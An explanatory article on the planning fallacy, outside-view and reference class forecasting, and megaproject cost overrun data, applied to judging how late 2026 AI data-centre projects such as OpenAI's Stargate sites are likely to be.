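# The planning fallacy and megaproject overruns as base rates for AI forecasts and plans

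## The planning fallacy and the outside view

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, held despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the late 1970s. As a remedy, they proposed finding out how similar projects turned out and using that to inform the forecast. People now apply both ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) when they ask whether companies will finish data centres and safety research on schedule, or whether forecasts predict advanced AI too early. Most experiments on the planning fallacy concern students and their coursework.

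Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. The students had also estimated how long they would take if everything went as well as it possibly could (27.4 days on average) and if everything went as poorly as it possibly could (48.6 days). The average thesis arrived about a week later than the average worst-case estimate, although a gap that small could be chance in a group of this size. Eleven of the 37 students finished by their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

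The averages exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters after the call, so the 55.5-day figure understates the true delay. Although the students' estimates were too short on average, they correlated with the actual times at r = .77, so students who expected to need longer generally did.

One way to express the error is the overrun ratio, the actual time or cost divided by the planned one, so that 1.5 means 50% over. For the theses it was 1.6. Buehler and colleagues ran three more studies in which students forecast their own work, and the averages give these ratios:

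| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun ratio | Finished by own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| School project, with the deadline written down first | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43.6% |
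| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29.3% |

The predictions are too optimistic every time, but the size of the error varies. Even among psychology students at the same stage of life, the ratio runs from 1.2 to 1.8 depending on the task and on how the researchers put the question. The students' predictions were also sincere. In the study of tasks for the coming week, they rated themselves 74% sure of meeting their schoolwork predictions, and the half who knew that the researchers would check were as optimistic as the rest.

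### Inside and outside views

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to the kind of information people use. A forecaster can look at the details of the case at hand, such as its steps, staff and special difficulties, or at how similar cases turned out. The past cases treated as similar are the reference class, and how often, or by how much, something happened in that class is the base rate. They argued that people rely on the details of the case even when those details are thin, and neglect the base rate even when they know it.

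Forecasts built from a plan's details tend to be too short, partly because many small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that planners who add a margin for slippage usually add too little, because they start from the original figure and stay close to it. They also noted that the error often persists where planners are penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

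Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) gave the two approaches their most common names in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Taking the inside view means forecasting by thinking through the steps and special features of the case at hand, while taking the outside view means setting those details aside and forecasting from how similar cases turned out. They illustrated this with an experience of Kahneman's, which the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at length in his 2007 blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.

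In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how many months they still needed to produce a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long other teams that had started from nothing had taken from a comparable stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up, and that none of the others he could think of had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how this team compared with those, he rated it slightly below average. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later, having taken more than three times as long as its most cautious estimate.

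The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate a few minutes earlier, but he had not used it. His later answer gave both a chance of never finishing and a range of times for the teams that did. An average over finished projects leaves out the first, just as the thesis averages leave out the four missing students. He also drew his reference class from memory, and nobody in the room checked it against a record.

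Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure had five steps: choose a reference class, estimate the distribution of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then pull the estimate towards the class average. If x is the intuitive estimate, m the class average and ρ the correlation between predictions and outcomes, the corrected forecast is

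m + ρ(x − m).

With perfect predictability (ρ = 1) the forecaster keeps the original estimate, and with none (ρ = 0) the class average is the best guess. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert to a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Under standard assumptions, the range of uncertainty is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for the whole class, so even a correlation of .40 makes it only 8% narrower.

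The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but planners' estimates nearly all err in the same direction, which the formula does not correct by itself. Applied to the thesis students' figures, it moves the average forecast from 33.9 days to 38.9, still more than two weeks too short. Kahneman and Tversky had a better idea for such cases, which was to estimate the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget rather than what it will cost. Development projects in different technologies have little in common in absolute cost, but their planners may be unrealistic in similar ways, which would make their percentage overruns comparable.

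Choosing the reference class remains a matter of judgment. The class for a new novel could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. A broader class gives more data but a looser comparison. Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions had almost no reference class, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. For such questions, they wrote, the expert has only the details of the case to go on. They also warned that nobody had yet systematically tested their procedure.

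### What students think about when they predict

If the theory is right, people making a forecast should think about their plans and hardly at all about their past experience. Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, 71% of the thoughts concerned plans for the project and how it would go, and another 3% concerned problems that might come up. Only 7% concerned past experience, and nearly all of those were about past successes.

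When the researchers asked, most of the students could recall a time they had finished late, but they explained it away. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary, and more specific to that one project, than the reasons they gave for a friend's. A student who blames a missed deadline on a broken printer sees no reason to expect the next project to run late.

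The next study tested whether reminding people of their past experience would improve their predictions. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer logged when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was then told to keep that experience in mind when predicting. A third group did the same, but also worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual margin, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen.

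Remembering the past made almost no difference by itself. The second group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, while the first group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The third group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of its members finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% in the first group. Having to connect the past to the present task therefore removed the average bias.

It is less clear why this worked. Only one in eight students in the third group mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts, and the group's predictions were not correlated with the habits they reported. Writing any more pessimistic story might have had the same effect, and Buehler and colleagues concede that they had no group to test that. In the think-aloud study, too, students who mentioned the past did not reliably make better forecasts, although so few mentioned it that the test was weak.

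### Less bias, same error

The third group's forecasts were less biased but no more accurate than the other groups', which popular accounts of this research usually leave out. Its predictions missed by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 in the first group. The bias shrank because some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. Similarly, the worst-case dates in the thesis study were less biased than the best estimates but missed by the same average of about 23 days. This kind of correction doesn't identify which projects will be late, but it is still useful where finishing late does more harm than finishing early.

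Students would have made worse predictions if they had taken their own history literally. They recalled finishing assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial on day 4.3 when they had one week and on day 9.1 when they had two. A forecast based on their recollections would have been too late by about 1.4 days in the first case and 3.6 in the second, whereas the group left to make its own predictions was too early by 1.3 days on average. The outside view was less accurate than the inside view here, even though the reference class, the same person doing similar work, seemed ideal. Perhaps the students misremembered, or perhaps a short tutorial was less like their other assignments than it seemed; Buehler and colleagues did not know which.

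Outside observers also mispredicted completion times. In the fifth study, 123 other students each received information about one member of the first group, including that person's own prediction, and forecast when he or she would finish. Some saw the person's plans, some saw the person's past record and some saw both. Far more observers mentioned the past record (48%) than did people doing the task (2.4%). The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, and the actual average was 6.8. Their forecasts were off by 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people themselves, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The observers were too pessimistic, while the people doing the task had been too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to be too optimistic whenever a task runs later than the person's past work did.

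In the study of tasks for the coming week, 62 students had schoolwork with a deadline set by someone else. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Only 38.7% finished by the time they had predicted, but 80.6% met the deadline. Their finishing times also correlated more strongly with the deadlines (.82) than with their own predictions (.36). Whether a project counts as late therefore depends on whether it is judged against the prediction or the deadline, and a deadline with consequences can lead people to finish closer to it.

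### Work since 2010

Later researchers have mostly extended the 1994 studies rather than repeated them. The closest follow-up is Friesdorf's 2020 dissertation, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, which Buehler supervised. In two studies with 322 participants, people said that on average they finish projects slightly later than they predict, but knowing this did not make their next prediction any later. In four further studies with 1,425 participants, Friesdorf led people through a structured comparison with their own past projects, adapted from the reference class forecasting that planners use for large infrastructure. This exercise reduced the optimistic bias in three of the four studies, which fits the older result that awareness is not enough but a procedure that forces the comparison usually helps.

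Other remedies have produced less consistent results. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) had people plan from the finished task back to the present, which led them to predict later and less biased dates. In their review of earlier attempts, breaking a task into parts and asking people to think about obstacles each helped in some experiments but not in others, and making a more detailed plan sometimes increased the optimism. At a 2018 conference, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues reported in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* that they could not replicate a 2004 finding that students overcame the fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam.

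*Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which Buehler and others followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic than individuals about when they would finish.

Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, offered a rival explanation, arguing that people do consult the past but remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. If so, asking people to recall old projects only repeats the error, and they need records instead. Friesdorf doubted that this matters much for work spread over days or weeks, since Roy's evidence comes largely from tasks of a few minutes.

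Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, tested how similar a past task has to be to improve a time estimate. Students who were about to format an essay for the first time predicted 15.6 minutes and took 33.8. A week later, facing the same essay again, they predicted 33.4 and took 30.1. Students who had built a toy castle in the first week predicted 19.7 minutes for the essay and took 38.1. Only experience of the same task removed the underestimate. In further experiments, telling people exactly how long they had taken the first time made no difference.

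These were estimates of working time, which Wiese and colleagues distinguish from finishing dates. People tend to be less biased about how many hours a task will take than about when they will finish it, because interruptions and competing work affect only the finishing date. *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reports that researchers disagree on whether people generally underestimate or overestimate the time they spend on a task.

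### Yudkowsky's version

Many people who argue about AI forecasts met these ideas through Yudkowsky's blog rather than through the journals. *Planning Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with three large projects. Denver International Airport opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. The Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, was 54 months late and cost $19 billion instead of $7 billion. The Sydney Opera House was planned for 1963 at $7 million and finished in 1973 at $102 million. Yudkowsky grants that people remember the disasters and that governments have poor incentives, then uses evidence from students to show that a bias in individual thinking also contributes.

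His most striking figures come from later work by Buehler's team, not from the five studies of 1994. Students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a personal academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. Kahneman and Tversky had reported milder overconfidence in estimates of quantities such as populations and distances, where the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time.

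Yudkowsky advises asking how long broadly similar projects took, ignoring whatever seems special about this one, and accepting the answer however long it sounds: "This answer is true. Deal with it." This goes further than Kahneman and Tversky, who weighted special features by how well they predict. Yudkowsky's example of Japanese students supports his advice well. They expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, finished one day before, and said this was usual for them. The tutorial students of 1994 also remembered finishing about a day before their deadlines, but for them that forecast would have been wrong.

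Yudkowsky also says that experienced outsiders are often much less optimistic than the planners and much more accurate, but he gives no source. The fifth study supports only the first part of this claim, since its observers were less optimistic but no more accurate. However, those observers were hardly experienced. They were students working from a page of notes about a stranger. The curriculum expert is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, and the outcome fell within his range of seven to ten years, but this is only one case, and people retell it because his forecast came true.

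In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the outside view would work for personal plans and some small organisations, but not for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport", and he did not say why. By then the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg had already begun to apply the method to transport projects, where planners could use recorded costs instead of memories. The post does not discuss AI, and Yudkowsky set different, narrower limits on the outside view when he later argued about AI forecasts.

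## Megaproject overruns and the forecasts built on them

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used written records of projects' planned and actual costs, whereas the curriculum expert relied on memory. Megaprojects are projects that cost about a billion dollars or more. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg summed up their record as an iron law: "Over budget, over time, over and over again." His *Introduction* (2017) to the *Oxford Handbook of Megaproject Management* adds benefits to the law: "Over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again." Rail projects, for example, cost 40% more than planned on average and attracted 34% less demand than forecast.

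### Where the figures come from

Flyvbjerg writes that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget. The figure goes back to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which covers 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects from 20 countries. Of these, 86% cost more than the estimate used to decide whether to build, and the average overrun was 28%. Most of the 258 were not megaprojects. Their costs ranged from $1.5 million to $8.5 billion and totaled about $90 billion, so at most about 90 of them can have cost $1 billion or more.

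The Oxford database that grew out of this work is much broader. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the database then held more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries. Of these, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% met their targets for cost, time and benefits. By July 2026 the database held more than 22,000 projects. Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier gave the latest figures on a podcast, which the Project Management Institute summarised in *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026): 50% of projects came in on budget or better, 8% were on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

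The 91.5% is the share of projects in the larger database that missed their budget, their schedule or both, whereas the older "nine out of ten" is the share of transport projects that overspent. About half of the projects in the larger database kept to budget, but only 8% kept to both budget and schedule, so about 42% kept to budget but finished late. Lateness is common across the database, but a forecaster who quotes 90% as the chance of overspending is using a figure for transport projects.

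Flyvbjerg gives fewer figures for the length of delays. Large dams took 45% longer than planned on average, so at that rate a dam planned for ten years would take 14.5. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector information technology (IT) project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected.

In 2014 Flyvbjerg also estimated that about one in a thousand megaprojects is on budget, on time and delivers the promised benefits. He got this figure by multiplying a one-in-ten chance of meeting each target. This assumes that the three outcomes are independent, which they probably aren't, because delays raise costs. The share later recorded was 0.5%, five times his estimate.

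### The base rate depends on the type of project

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared cost overruns for 11,011 projects of 23 types. They measured from the final investment decision and removed inflation. Eleven of the types give an idea of the spread:

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun ratio | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
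| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 4% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 1.18 | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 1.58 | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

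A planner who gave a billion-dollar solar farm and a billion-dollar nuclear plant the same allowance for overruns would be badly wrong about at least one of them. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, which draws on a similar set of projects, reports that 61% of solar projects and 3% of nuclear power plants finished at or under budget.

Researchers at Boston University compiled a separate dataset of 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024 in 83 countries, and it gives a similar ranking. More than 60% of the projects ran over budget, but solar and transmission projects often finished early or under budget (Boston University, 2025).

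The 23 types do not include data centres. The closest are probably buildings, for the structure, and power plants and transmission lines, for the electricity supply. Their mean overruns range from 8% to 58%, so the expected overrun depends heavily on which type is used.

The sample is not random either, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues included only projects with good written records. They think this makes their figures too low, since organisations that keep good records probably also manage projects well. But the figures could also be too high, because some of the data come from auditors' reports, and auditors have more reason to examine a project in trouble.

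### Fat tails

IT projects had a higher mean overrun than rail projects, but a smaller share of them went more than 50% over. This is because IT overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are common enough to account for most of the average.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One project in six, however, overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Hardly any project may have had a cost overrun close to 27%. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have given most projects money they did not need and left the worst sixth far short.

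The 2026 comparison describes the tail with a Pareto distribution. Above some threshold k, the share of projects whose overrun ratio exceeds x is

(k/x)^α,

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. For solar, wind, transmission and pipelines together, Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated α at 2.63. At that value, about 16% of the projects that exceed a given ratio in the tail also exceed twice that ratio. For the other 19 types together α was 0.97, and the corresponding share is 51%.

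When α is 1 or less, the fitted curve has no finite average. Real projects have finite costs, but the average of a sample keeps shifting as projects are added, because a single new disaster can change it. The mean IT overrun was 27% in the 2011 sample and 73% in the much larger 2026 one, although the two samples may also differ in other ways.

Some construction is more predictable than this. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compared the 23 types separately and found an α of 1 or less only for IT. IT makes up more than half of the projects in the group of 19 types, so it probably accounts for much of that group's extreme result. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two groups to modularity, meaning building from many identical units such as solar cells. But they had no measure of modularity, and the four types they classed as fully modular were the four with the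 lowest overruns, so that group was bound to look better.

### Optimism, misrepresentation and selection

In their 2002 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues attributed these overruns to strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understating of cost or time to get a project approved, rather than to the honest optimism of the planning fallacy. They argued that if estimates were merely imprecise, about as many would be too high as too low, and that forecasters would improve with experience. But 86% of the estimates were too low, and accuracy had not improved in 70 years. They found it hard to believe that a whole profession could stay honestly optimistic for so long without learning.

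That last step is weak, because the students in the 1994 experiments stayed optimistic even though most could remember finishing late. Better evidence of deception comes from people who admitted to it. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American transit planners, who told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a 2013 newspaper column that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". These admissions show that misrepresentation happens, but not how often, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded that they had no final proof that it was the main cause.

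Private companies have reasons to understate costs too. When the Channel Tunnel's owner sold shares to the public in 1987, it said in its prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can also arise when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose that every road a ministry is considering would really cost £100 million, and that honest engineers are equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million. Their estimates are right on average, but if the ministry approves only the roads estimated at £80 million, every road it builds will go 25% over budget. Such selection would also explain why experience doesn't help, because it continues as long as estimates contain errors and cheap-looking projects get approved. This weakens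 the argument that one-sided errors are evidence of lying, but it doesn't establish how much of the recorded 28% overrun came from selection.

Flyvbjerg calls his account of project selection "survival of the unfittest". If promoters understate costs by different amounts, the projects with the largest understatements tend to look best on paper and so get built.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Honest optimists need to see how similar projects turned out. Dishonest promoters already know, and will change only if they no longer gain from understating costs. The 2002 study recommends penalties for foreseeable errors, more transparency, and making private investors carry some of the risk. If selection is to blame, training or punishing the estimators won't help. The ministry in the example needs to either get more precise estimates before it chooses or expect the roads it picked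 for their low estimates to cost more than estimated.

A base rate is useful whether overruns come from optimism, deception or selection, because the overruns of past projects already include the usual effects of all three for projects of that type. Someone forecasting the cost of a newly approved railway does not need to know why earlier railways cost more than expected, as long as the new one went through a similar process. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, similarly argues that forecasting from base rates bypasses both optimism and misrepresentation.

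Adding the same percentage to every railway's cost estimate is less helpful for choosing between projects. Their ranking stays the same, so the one with the most understated cost may still win. Promoters who know that a reviewer will add 40% can also lower their estimates beforehand.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects a plan's cost or duration by the recorded distribution of overruns in its reference class. It puts into practice Kahneman and Tversky's idea of comparing percentage overruns. For a cost estimate, it works as follows:

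1. Choose a class of completed projects that is similar enough to the new one and large enough to give a distribution.
2. Work out each project's percentage overrun and plot the share of projects that exceeded each level.
3. Decide what risk of going over the new budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that this share of past projects exceeded, and add that percentage to the estimate. The addition is called the uplift.

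If the uplift is u, the new budget is the original estimate × (1 + u).

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared uplifts of this kind for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg applies them to a rail project with an initial estimate of £4 billion. If the investors accept a 50% risk of an overrun, the uplift is 40%, or £1.6 billion, and the budget becomes £5.6 billion. If they accept only a 10% risk, the uplift is about 68%, or £2.7 billion, and the budget becomes £6.7 billion. An organisation that could not raise more money halfway through might well pay the extra £1.1 billion for greater certainty, while one with large reserves might not.

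The uplifts depend on the records behind them, and those have changed. The 2002 study had 58 rail projects with an average overrun of 45%, whereas the 2026 comparison has 372 with an average of 39%. Because fat tails make the average unstable, the method uses a point on the distribution instead, but that point does not show how large the overruns beyond it are. Adding 50% to an IT budget would leave an 18% risk of an overrun. According to the figures in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, the IT projects that went more than 50% over had an average overrun of 447%, or a cost of about five and a half times the estimate.

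Some projects seem to have no reference class. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg (2025) recalls a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost risk of dismantling nuclear plants with little past data. The official proposed using overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor and raising the figure as experience accumulated. Flyvbjerg had assumed that other projects offered no lessons for one so unusual, but he came to think the official was right. Nuclear decommissioning has since averaged an overrun of 34% across the 16 projects in the 2026 comparison, slightly less than tunnels or rail, which suggests that transport overruns were a sensible starting point but not necessarily a floor.

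Evidence that the method improves forecasts is weaker than its reputation suggests. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its users. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* asserts that it has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting. But endorsements and adoption don't test the method. A proper test would apply the uplifts to projects outside the original class and compare the corrected budgets with the final costs. It would have to measure both the bias and the size of the errors, because a correction can remove the bias without making the errors smaller, as in the computer tutorial experiment.

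### Which estimate counts as the plan?

A project has many cost estimates over its life, and the size of its overrun depends on which one the researcher compares with the final cost. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but only three times the estimate made the year before construction began.

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made the 2002 study's use of early estimates a central objection to it. Early estimates describe an unfinished design, so measuring from them produces larger overruns than measuring from the contract price. Projects also change in scope. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate, so its final cost was for a different railway from the one planned. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also argued that error and lying are not the only possible explanations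 for overruns, since large projects can cost more for many other reasons.

In the 2002 study, Flyvbjerg defended his baseline on the grounds that whoever approves a project has only the estimate available that day, so that is the estimate to check when judging whether the decision was well informed. He also argues that some changes of scope were foreseeable. Promoters may leave out safety or environmental work to keep the first figure low, then add it later, a practice known as salami tactics. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2018), a reply to the critics, added that researchers must use the same baseline and price level throughout and must not discard outliers. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) disagreed, maintaining that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rested on methodological artefacts.

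Flyvbjerg has the better argument about the baseline for advising the people who approve projects, because they will have to find the money whether it goes on mistakes or on better crossings. The critics are more convincing about causes, since an overrun measured from an early estimate does not show whether anyone was optimistic, lied or changed the design. Their objection also means that forecasters can apply an uplift only to estimates made at the same stage as those in the reference class. Adding 40% to a price that contractors have agreed would probably be too much, and adding it to a figure announced before anyone has designed the project could be far too little.

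## Lab plans for data centres and for safety research

Records of past overruns apply to AI most directly where a company has promised a specific result by a set date. A data centre due in June that opens in September is three months late, and anyone who knows when work began can calculate its overrun ratio. Plans for safety research can also have an owner and a date, but it is often much harder to tell whether the company has succeeded.

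### How many data centres will be late?

Developers measure data centres by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) would supply about a million American homes. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), written for the research firm Sightline Climate, estimated that 30–50% of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open that year. Wang counted at least 16 GW due across about 140 large projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of building work, which typically takes 12 to 18 months.

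If none of that 11 GW opened in 2026, 69% of the year's capacity would be late, so the 30–50% estimate does not follow from these counts alone. Wang based it on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same figures in July from a firm called Currence. The figures match so exactly that they are probably not an independent estimate.

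The satellite-data company SynMax reached a similar result for the Financial Times by a different method, comparing satellite images of cleared land and foundations with permits, company statements and interviews. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, about 40% of the American projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late.

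One of them was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas. It belongs to Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. By early April 2026, the builders had cleared six plots and started work on one. OpenAI replied that its programme was "on schedule", and Oracle said that every site it was developing for OpenAI was on time.

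Oracle and SynMax may have had different dates in mind. Tom's Hardware says the whole campus is due for delivery in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites by a research organisation that tracks AI, gives that date for the handover of the first building only and late 2028 for completion of the campus. In June, Oracle said delivery to its customer would begin in the first half of 2027 and some of the site's power had arrived more than a month early. Work on one building in April 2026 would be alarming under the first schedule but not the other two.

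Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, another research firm, criticised the Sightline estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They argued that it included announcements nobody should have believed. One developer had promised a 5 GW campus with 300 MW running in 2026, but its website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the site. They also thought Sightline had missed a lot of real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves.

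SemiAnalysis's forecast for the data centres that large cloud companies build for themselves in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months. This is good evidence that its forecasts are stable, but not that builders keep their promises, because SemiAnalysis had already left out projects it found unrealistic or assumed later dates for them.

The dispute is largely about which projects to count when calculating the share that is late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) comes closest to giving a base rate. In the past, about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within the next four quarters opened on time. The bank expected this to fall to about 60% of capacity for the coming year and 50% over two years.

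SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) uses a much looser set of plans, counting projects that had at some point claimed a 2026 opening. There were nearly 600 of these, totalling over 30 GW, but by April only about 200 projects and 10 GW still looked likely to open that year. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported Oracle saying that 90% of the capacity it delivered in one quarter was on or ahead of schedule, a figure that leaves out any capacity due that quarter but not delivered.

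| What is counted | Estimate from | Share late |
|---|---|---|
| Everything once announced for 2026 | SynMax | About two-thirds |
| Large projects worldwide due in 2026, by capacity | Wang | 30–50% |
| US projects due in 2026 | SynMax, in Tom's Hardware | About 40%, by over three months |
| Data centres scheduled for the next four quarters | Goldman Sachs | 28% in the past, about 40% of capacity expected |
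| Capacity that Oracle delivered in one quarter | Oracle, in Fortune | 10% |

Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell data on data centres, so each gains if customers distrust public schedules or a competitor's figures. The Sightline Climate (2026) press release that publicised the 30–50% estimate also launched a newsletter and listed the firm's clients, including the energy companies EDF and NextEra. Oracle and OpenAI need investors to believe their sites are on time.

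SemiAnalysis is right that announced projects where construction hasn't started are a poor guide to sites where the steel is already up. But the reference class has to be fixed when the completion dates are announced. If an analyst removes a project from the 2026 list once its date looks impossible, the remaining projects will seem punctual even if many on the original list are late. A forecaster can avoid this by sorting projects in advance, for example by whether they have permits, financing and a power connection, and keeping a separate base rate for each group.

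Most figures from autumn 2026 have no denominator. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reported that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the investment involved at $64 billion. Neither number is a rate, and a growing industry will have more cancellations even if each project is no more likely to be cancelled than before. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays as real but only part of the story.

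Better evidence of delays comes from Microsoft, a customer of neoclouds, which are smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that late delivery by neoclouds had held down Microsoft's spending. Microsoft cut its capital-spending forecast for the year by $5 billion as a result, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Wang had told Latitude Media earlier in the year that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, and SemiAnalysis's examples are consistent with this.

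### Three sites and their dates

Stargate's first site is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe began building in June 2024. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) said it expected to energise the first two buildings in the first half of that year and to complete six more by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements when each building was fully running:

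| Buildings | Crusoe's date in March 2025 | Running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of 2025 | Late September 2025 |
| 2 | First half of 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 | Late May 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | About 1 November 2026 (projected) |

Crusoe's plan allowed about 15 and a half months for the six later buildings. If the last two started operating on 1 November, the work took about 19 and a half months, an overrun ratio of roughly 1.3. However, the November date is Epoch AI's extrapolation, which assumed that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had from a similar stage. The last firm figure is from Oracle's September earnings call, when the company said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

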